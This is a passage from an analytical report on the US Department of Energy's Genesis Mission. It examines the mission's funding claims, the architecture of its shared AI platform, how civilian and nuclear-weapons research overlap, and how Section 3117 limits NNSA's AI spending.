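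The White House described the $5 billion as "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies. The total may not all be cash, because it includes datasets and the use of research facilities as well as research awards and future funding competitions. Much of it is also not new money. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told a House committee it would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies. He said at the same hearing that total federal funding for research would fall in 2027.

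The White House did not divide the total by agency in its announcement, but FedScoop and Skinner reported several large parts of it.

| Agency | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | More than $200 million | Fiscal 2026 | Several challenges, with $30 million for a biosecurity computing project |
| Department of War | More than $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Several challenges, with $150 million for the same project |
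| NSF | $400 million | Four years | 20 automated laboratories that researchers can program |
| NSF | $83 million | Not given | Six centers for scientific data |
| NSF | $100 million | Proposals due November 2026 | Datasets for training AI |

These add up to about $2.1 billion, which leaves more than half of the total unexplained. The Department of War's share is at least $1.5 billion, several times the size of DOE's whole competition. This is the best financial evidence that Genesis is more military than its publicity suggests. Scoles could not have used it, because the department announced it five weeks after her article.

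The $1.5 billion figure reveals little about nuclear-weapons work. When Emil Michael, the department's research chief, explained the spending at the summit, he talked about quantum computing, biological manufacturing, digital twins and weaknesses in American supply chains. The biosecurity project is a partnership with Livermore, so it could easily be mistaken for nuclear work in a list of contracts. The department shares with NNSA the challenge on designing weapon components, and some of the money may go to that work, but the department has not said how much. Most of the $1.5 billion was planned for fiscal 2027 and had not yet been spent when the department announced it.

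Wilkinson reported that companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to AI models, and tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge for use). The cash value of these in-kind contributions depends on the prices the companies put on them.

### Complaints from researchers

Scientists also worry that Genesis will take money from other research. Gil disputed reports of this when he spoke to Zhang in November.

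For 2027, the Department of Energy requested $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, $1.1 billion less than in 2026, and called Genesis "a primary focus" for what remained. Yet the total for all the offices under Gil would rise by $116 million, to $8.38 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. That total is about $1.24 billion more than the Office of Science request, and nearly all of the difference is presumably for the proposed AI and quantum office. A physicist who saw those numbers could reasonably suspect that the administration wanted to move money from existing research to AI.

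One good reply is that the White House planned to take the $1.2 billion from unspent infrastructure funds, so on paper it would not have come out of science. Another is that the exchange has not happened, because both chambers rejected the new office and the House wants to raise the Office of Science's budget.

Whether the money DOE has already awarded was diverted is harder to judge. IFP wrote that most of it came from the regular budget, including work that the Office of Science was already funding, and from funds that laboratories set aside for their own research. This money could therefore have paid for something else. In Gil's favor, much of it seems to be staying in the same fields. DOE's fusion program chose the fusion topics in the RFA, and its computing program would support only projects that advance its own mission. A fusion researcher who uses AI may have gained from Genesis,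 while a colleague whose work has no use for AI can no longer compete for that part of the budget. Whether this counts as diversion depends on whether one sees the money as meant for fusion research in general or for the kinds that DOE funded before.

IFP was sympathetic to Genesis but thought DOE should keep supporting basic research outside it. It argued that AI will speed up some fields less than others because they lack the necessary data or instruments. It also noted that important advances such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR grew partly out of small, early investments by DOE.

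IFP's main complaint was that 26 goals are too many. It wrote that the executive order compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project, "but the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26." DOE is also trying to build a platform that any scientist could use, which is a different job from solving specific problems at particular laboratories. IFP wanted the department to decide which job came first, choose a handful of challenges, and set targets that Congress could check. It gave the nuclear-energy challenge, which has numerical targets, as a good example.

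The awards partly support this. Most of the 297 projects are nine-month trials on a wide range of subjects, and it is hard to see how they form a national effort on anything. But starting with many small projects is reasonable if nobody yet knows where AI will help most, as long as DOE drops those that fail. There are also political reasons for a long list of challenges. IFP admitted that a shorter one would benefit some laboratories more than others, and that members of Congress might oppose funding that did nothing for their states. The government has since expanded the list instead, to 33 challenges, and brought in more agencies.

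A shorter list could easily have a higher proportion of weapons work than the one Scoles criticized. IFP advised DOE to concentrate on work that companies cannot easily do, such as basic science, national problems like the power grid, and classified research. NNSA's challenges would fit that advice well.

### What the public figures leave out

No public source found so far breaks down NNSA's Genesis spending by challenge or shows how much of the $115 million the agency has used. NNSA can also pay for AI from its computing, warhead or factory budgets, and that spending might never be labeled as Genesis. Aires Tide, by contrast, is labeled as Genesis although the work began before Genesis did.

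Shared equipment causes a similar problem on the civilian side. If the Office of Science pays for a supercomputer or an AI model and weapons scientists later use it, the whole cost still counts as science. The reverse can happen when NNSA lets civilian researchers use a machine it bought for the weapons program. Dividing the costs fairly would require knowing how much time each group spent on the machine, which the budget documents are not designed to show.

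Some spending details have to stay secret because they could reveal a particular warhead's design or schedule. IFP suggested that DOE could report its progress on national security to Congress in classified briefings, which would help lawmakers but not the public. A rounded annual figure for NNSA's spending on each challenge would probably reveal very little sensitive information.

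## Whether civilian and weapons research can be kept apart

DOE intends civilian and weapons researchers in Genesis to share AI models, software and technical leaders, but most of their computers and data remain separate. The label "science" or "defense" therefore usually indicates who pays for a project and why, but doesn't reliably indicate who will eventually use the results. This weakens both sides' arguments a little, because research outside Scoles's seven challenges might also help weapons scientists, and DOE cannot show that research will stay civilian by pointing to the office that funds it.

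### How the platform fits together

The Genesis platform mostly connects computers, data and models that DOE's laboratories already have. DOE's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a set of slides for people applying for Genesis funding, has the clearest diagram of it. Three groups are building the platform under one technical leadership. The Office of Science pays for two of them, the American Science Cloud (AmSC) and the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon). NNSA pays for the third, which DOE calls only "NNSA-Funded Teams".

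AmSC is the part of Genesis that researchers log in to. With one account, a physicist should be able to find a dataset in a central catalog, choose an AI model, run a job on another laboratory's supercomputer and collect the results. DOE wants AI agents to be able to do the same. *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026), a talk for particle physicists, listed what was available in May: the catalog, data transfer, AI models from industry, and remote jobs at the big civilian computing centers at Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge. AmSC began as a civilian project, since Congress provided $40 million for it four months before Trump launched Genesis, which then adopted it, according to Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing.

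ModCon supplies much of what goes into the cloud. Its teams prepare data, train models and write reusable software, such as tools for coordinating several AI agents. Department of Energy (2026) says 16 early model teams shaped the platform's requirements. One of them, at Argonne, is working on a version of AlphaFold, the protein-folding program, for microelectronics.

Much less is public about the NNSA-funded teams. DOE has named the 12 of its 17 laboratories that are behind AmSC, and the three weapons laboratories are not among them. There appears to be no similar public list for the NNSA teams, nor any public account of which parts of the platform they are building. The organization chart in American Science Cloud's *AmSC November Webinar Slides* has a place for "NNSA Liaisons", so the two sides do have regular contact.

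The people in charge also come from both weapons and civilian laboratories. Grisham (2026), a Sandia employee who helps lead the data team, named 17 technical leaders and operations staff in a talk in May. Nine of them work at the weapons laboratories, including the technical director, Brian Spears of Livermore. The teams for models, infrastructure, data and partnerships each have one leader from a weapons laboratory and one from a civilian laboratory. The weapons laboratories do plenty of civilian research, so this does not make the platform a weapons project, but the people designing it certainly know what weapons scientists need.

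### What the two sides share

Sokhansanj explained dual use to Scoles using the example of a particle accelerator, which civilian and weapons scientists would have to take turns using. An AI model is easier to share because anyone with permission can copy it. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes DOE's plan to keep Genesis models and AI agents in a searchable repository so that people can reuse them "across DOE and NNSA missions".

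Data will be less widely shared. The data team is writing common standards for civilian and weapons research, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Data Team*. The standards will also cover "product realization" data, NNSA's usual term for turning a weapon design into finished parts. But each laboratory or program will keep its own data and decide who can use them. Grisham described a shared catalog in which every dataset, model and computer has a "card" describing it. A scientist could therefore learn that a dataset exists without being able to open it.

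Civilian and weapons scientists mostly use different computers. Oak Ridge's computing center, OLCF, bars users from handling classified information on its machines or using them for "the design or development of nuclear, biological, or chemical weapons". The *Appropriate Use Policy* of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, another AmSC partner, has a similar rule. These rules would stop someone from using AmSC to design a warhead on Oak Ridge's supercomputer, but they would not necessarily stop a weapons scientist from taking a model that a civilian team trained there and running it elsewhere.

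NNSA will run its first Genesis projects on its own cloud system for Restricted Data, which it announced in June. NNSA (2026) wrote that the system will connect its laboratories, plants and other sites and support product development, simulation and data analysis. NNSA set it up with Amazon Web Services, which is also one of AmSC's industry partners.

The Department of Energy (DOE) wants the same general software design to work for both civilian and weapons research. In *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, it promises a platform for "open, restricted, and classified environments". Grisham referred to green, yellow and red "security fabrics", which probably correspond to those three levels. It is unclear whether the classified part will be a full copy of the open one, or who will approve moving a model between them.

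Moving a model into a classified system is much easier than getting it out. OpenAI did not build its models for weapons work, but Los Alamos runs them on its classified Venado supercomputer. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that NNSA was using the machine to study how plutonium ages. If NNSA trained such a model further on warhead data, it would normally have to keep the new version secret, because a model can reveal its training data. Civilian researchers would get back little more than general lessons about method.

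Williams has a strong reason to use AI from outside NNSA. FedScoop reported that at the Amazon event in June he compared AI to a river, with industry in the fastest current and organizations that set up silos drifting toward the bank. He said NNSA was the leading customer for supercomputers for 30 years, but industry now spends far more on AI than the government does.

Sharing data could also make some civilian research more secret. Grisham listed "mosaic effects", in which several harmless facts together reveal a secret, among the problems Genesis has yet to solve. For example, a plant's purchases of an alloy, the size of its furnace and a published paper on the alloy might together suggest which weapon part the plant makes. A person who had all three might never connect them, but an AI agent searching the whole catalog could do so quickly. If DOE responds by restricting civilian data, researchers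 will lose access to some of it even if no weapons scientist ever uses their work.

The rules for this are unfinished. Grisham's list also included data-use agreements between laboratories, plants and other sites, and the question of whether AI agents should have the same access as people. In February, the Department of Energy wrote that it "must develop" ways to govern data across classification levels before its system for nuclear emergencies could go into use.

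AmSC has few users so far. In September 2026, it was open only to Phase I teams from the RFA that had approval to use its AI models, according to American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its *Getting Started* page includes login instructions for staff at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, but they too must belong to an approved project. This is good evidence that DOE now runs AmSC as a service for civilian research.

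Access will probably widen. FedScoop reported that Oak Ridge has worked on a single login for any partner institution, from laboratories to private companies. The American Science Cloud's home page invites companies to test their technology on "extreme-scale scientific and national security workloads", so its managers evidently expect it to serve more than science.

### Materials for batteries and for warheads

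Two challenges on the February list show how much of the work could overlap. Number 14 is about materials for batteries, energy systems and other mostly civilian products, while number 12 is about materials for nuclear deterrence. (The RFA has its own numbering, in which the civilian challenge is topic 12.)

Both challenges depend on a closed loop, in which the results of each experiment improve the choice of the next. Suppose an engineer needs an alloy that stays strong at high temperatures. An AI model, trained on simulations and earlier measurements, predicts the strength of thousands of possible mixtures. A robotic laboratory makes and tests the few most promising ones. The software compares the measurements with the predictions, corrects the model and chooses the next batch. These steps would be much the same whether the engineer was designing a power-plant turbine or the shell of a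 warhead's reentry vehicle.

| Step | Civilian materials (14) | Materials for deterrence (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Properties needed in batteries, structures and other products | Requirements for weapon parts, including new military needs |
| Predict | AI models that include physics, trained on large materials datasets | Physics simulations on supercomputers |
| Make and measure | Synthesis, then study with tools such as x-rays and neutrons | Robotic laboratories and sensors on the production line |
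| Learn | Results improve the next prediction | Results improve the model of how the material performs |
| Put to use | A faster route to market | Evidence for approval, shared across sites, and correction of faults during production |

The prediction, experiment and learning steps are closely matched in civilian and weapons research. NNSA could use civilian software that chooses the next experiment or runs a robot, and perhaps a civilian model of ordinary metals. It would also benefit from progress on what DOE calls "inverse design", in which software starts with the desired properties and works backward to a material. Tri-Valley CAREs warns about this indirect help.

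The first and last steps differ more. A company can test a complete battery, sell it and learn from its failures, but NNSA cannot test a complete warhead that way. It therefore needs much more evidence that the material will behave as expected, so DOE describes the approval process in detail for number 12 but barely mentions it for number 14.

The data and facilities differ too. The civilian challenge would use DOE's materials databases and large instruments that outside scientists can apply to use. For the deterrence challenge, DOE cites NNSA's specialized test facilities and "decades of mission data", much of which is presumably classified. Few laboratories can handle plutonium, and a model trained on battery materials would be little help in working out how to purify it.

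But number 12 covers "nuclear and non-nuclear materials", and the overlap is much greater for the non-nuclear ones, because warheads also contain metals and plastics that have civilian uses. The Department of Energy expects benefits in both directions. It wrote that the deterrence work could be a model for manufacturing in energy, chemicals and aerospace, and that the civilian work would strengthen "economic and national security". In its slides for applicants, the department combined the two, promising under national security to discover "mission-ready materials for defense and industry".

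Funding and management are separate so far. The RFA invited applications for the civilian challenge, while NNSA is handling the security challenges "through a separate mechanism", according to the same slides. The comparison shows that sharing models between the two materials challenges would be useful and fairly easy, but no public example of this has turned up.

### What Section 3117 restricts

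Section 3117 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 addresses the mixing of weapons and civilian AI research, but its main effect is to keep NNSA's money for nuclear work. Trump signed the act in December 2025, less than a month after he launched Genesis. The section's text is in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, part of an online collection of AI laws and policies.

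The section allows NNSA to spend its AI money only "to support the nuclear security missions of the Administration". This covers money for AI research, for programs that use AI, and for the computers and other infrastructure they need. The section does not define those missions, but NNSA's work includes nonproliferation and emergency response as well as warheads. The limit applies from fiscal 2026 onward. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal law, lists it as section 6340 of the US Code's title on the armed forces. The $115 million that Congress gave NNSA for AI in July 2025 has a similar limit.

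The section does not prevent other parts of DOE, or other agencies, from setting up lasting AI research programs for national security. NNSA's laboratories and plants may support such programs if a customer outside DOE pays the full cost, including infrastructure and utilities, and the work does not interfere with the site's nuclear security mission.

| What moves | Effect of Section 3117 |
|---|---|
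| NNSA's AI money to purely civilian research | Blocked |
| NNSA's AI money to the shared platform | Allowed if the spending supports nuclear security |
| Use of NNSA's AI computers by another agency for national security | Allowed at full cost, if nuclear work does not suffer |
| Use of NNSA's AI computers by the Office of Science | Unclear |
| Office of Science money to a weapons laboratory | Not restricted |
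| Civilian models, data and results to NNSA | Not restricted |
| NNSA's models to civilian researchers | Not directly restricted, though secrecy rules still apply |

The Office of Science cannot use the full-cost exception, because it is part of DOE. The exception also covers only national-security AI programs, so a university doing cancer research could not use it even if it offered to pay. Each would probably have to argue that its work also supports NNSA's mission, for example by improving software that weapons scientists use.

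Livermore had its Tuolumne supercomputer before the law took effect, but Section 3117 also covers money for "sustaining" AI hardware. If NNSA counts Tuolumne's upkeep as AI spending, it may have to explain how the protein research done on the machine supports nuclear security. NNSA could reasonably reply that open research helps it recruit scientists and test its software, but the section does not specify whether such indirect benefits are enough.

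Section 3117 strongly protects NNSA's weapons budget against civilian projects that would use it up, but it does not address critics' fear that civilian science will help build weapons. The Office of Science can pay to develop an AI model, and NNSA can then use it for weapons work without sharing the cost. Like the secrecy rules, the law therefore makes it easier for weapons scientists to benefit from civilian research than for civilian scientists to benefit from weapons research.

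### What happens to a university researcher's model

Suppose a university team wins an award through the RFA and trains a model that predicts how alloys behave. The Department of Energy's RFA is inconsistent about what happens next. In the summary, the department wrote that successful models "may be integrated" into AmSC, but in the statement of purpose it wrote that any resulting models, workflows and data "will be integrated into the larger Genesis Mission capabilities". Later on the same page, it went back to "may". A researcher should probably expect integration if the model works well.

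DOE also expects teams to put their models and data on the platform when practical, with descriptions that let "other appropriately authorized users" find and reuse them. It does not explain there who can get authorization. In its passages on integration and reuse, DOE does not exclude NNSA or forbid weapons research. It does not promise NNSA access either, but the plan for a repository that serves NNSA's missions suggests that some NNSA staff will have access.

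The agreement for each award could limit the use of the research for weapons. DOE is using "other transaction" agreements, which leave more room for negotiation than ordinary grants, so a university could ask for such a limit. It might not succeed. The standard federal grant rules, which DOE lists among the regulations for the RFA, let the government use copyrighted work from an award for federal purposes, which include maintaining warheads.

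A limit would also achieve little if the team published its model. DOE expects teams to publish their data in public or specialist repositories when a project ends, according to *Data Management*, its guidance for award winners. A scientist at Los Alamos could use a published model as easily as anyone else, just as weapons scientists have always read published papers. Genesis makes reuse easier because the model would come in a standard format with a description and test results.

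Some teams will include people from the weapons laboratories from the start. A Phase II team, which can expect $6 million to $15 million over three years, must have one partner from industry and another from a national laboratory or a Department of Energy (DOE) research facility. DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) says that NNSA's laboratories count. In April, DOE added that other NNSA sites with operating contracts, which would include weapons plants, could apply on the same terms. Livermore scientists who work with a team on an alloy will know the model well and may later find another use for it, even if the project itself need not involve warheads.

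How likely NNSA is to use a model from civilian research depends mostly on the model's subject. NNSA has obvious uses for models of metals, radiation-resistant chips or factory equipment, and few for a model of soil microbes. All of these models could come from the same competition and have the same "science" label.

A researcher who objects to weapons work would need to know who can use the model now and whether that could change. The Department of Energy (DOE) tells teams that the rules on who may use data, and for what purpose, "may change throughout the lifecycle of the data". It also plans to record where data come from and who uses them. If it kept similar records for models, DOE could tell researchers when NNSA had copied their work, or at least publish the number of copies each year, without revealing what the weapons scientists did with them.
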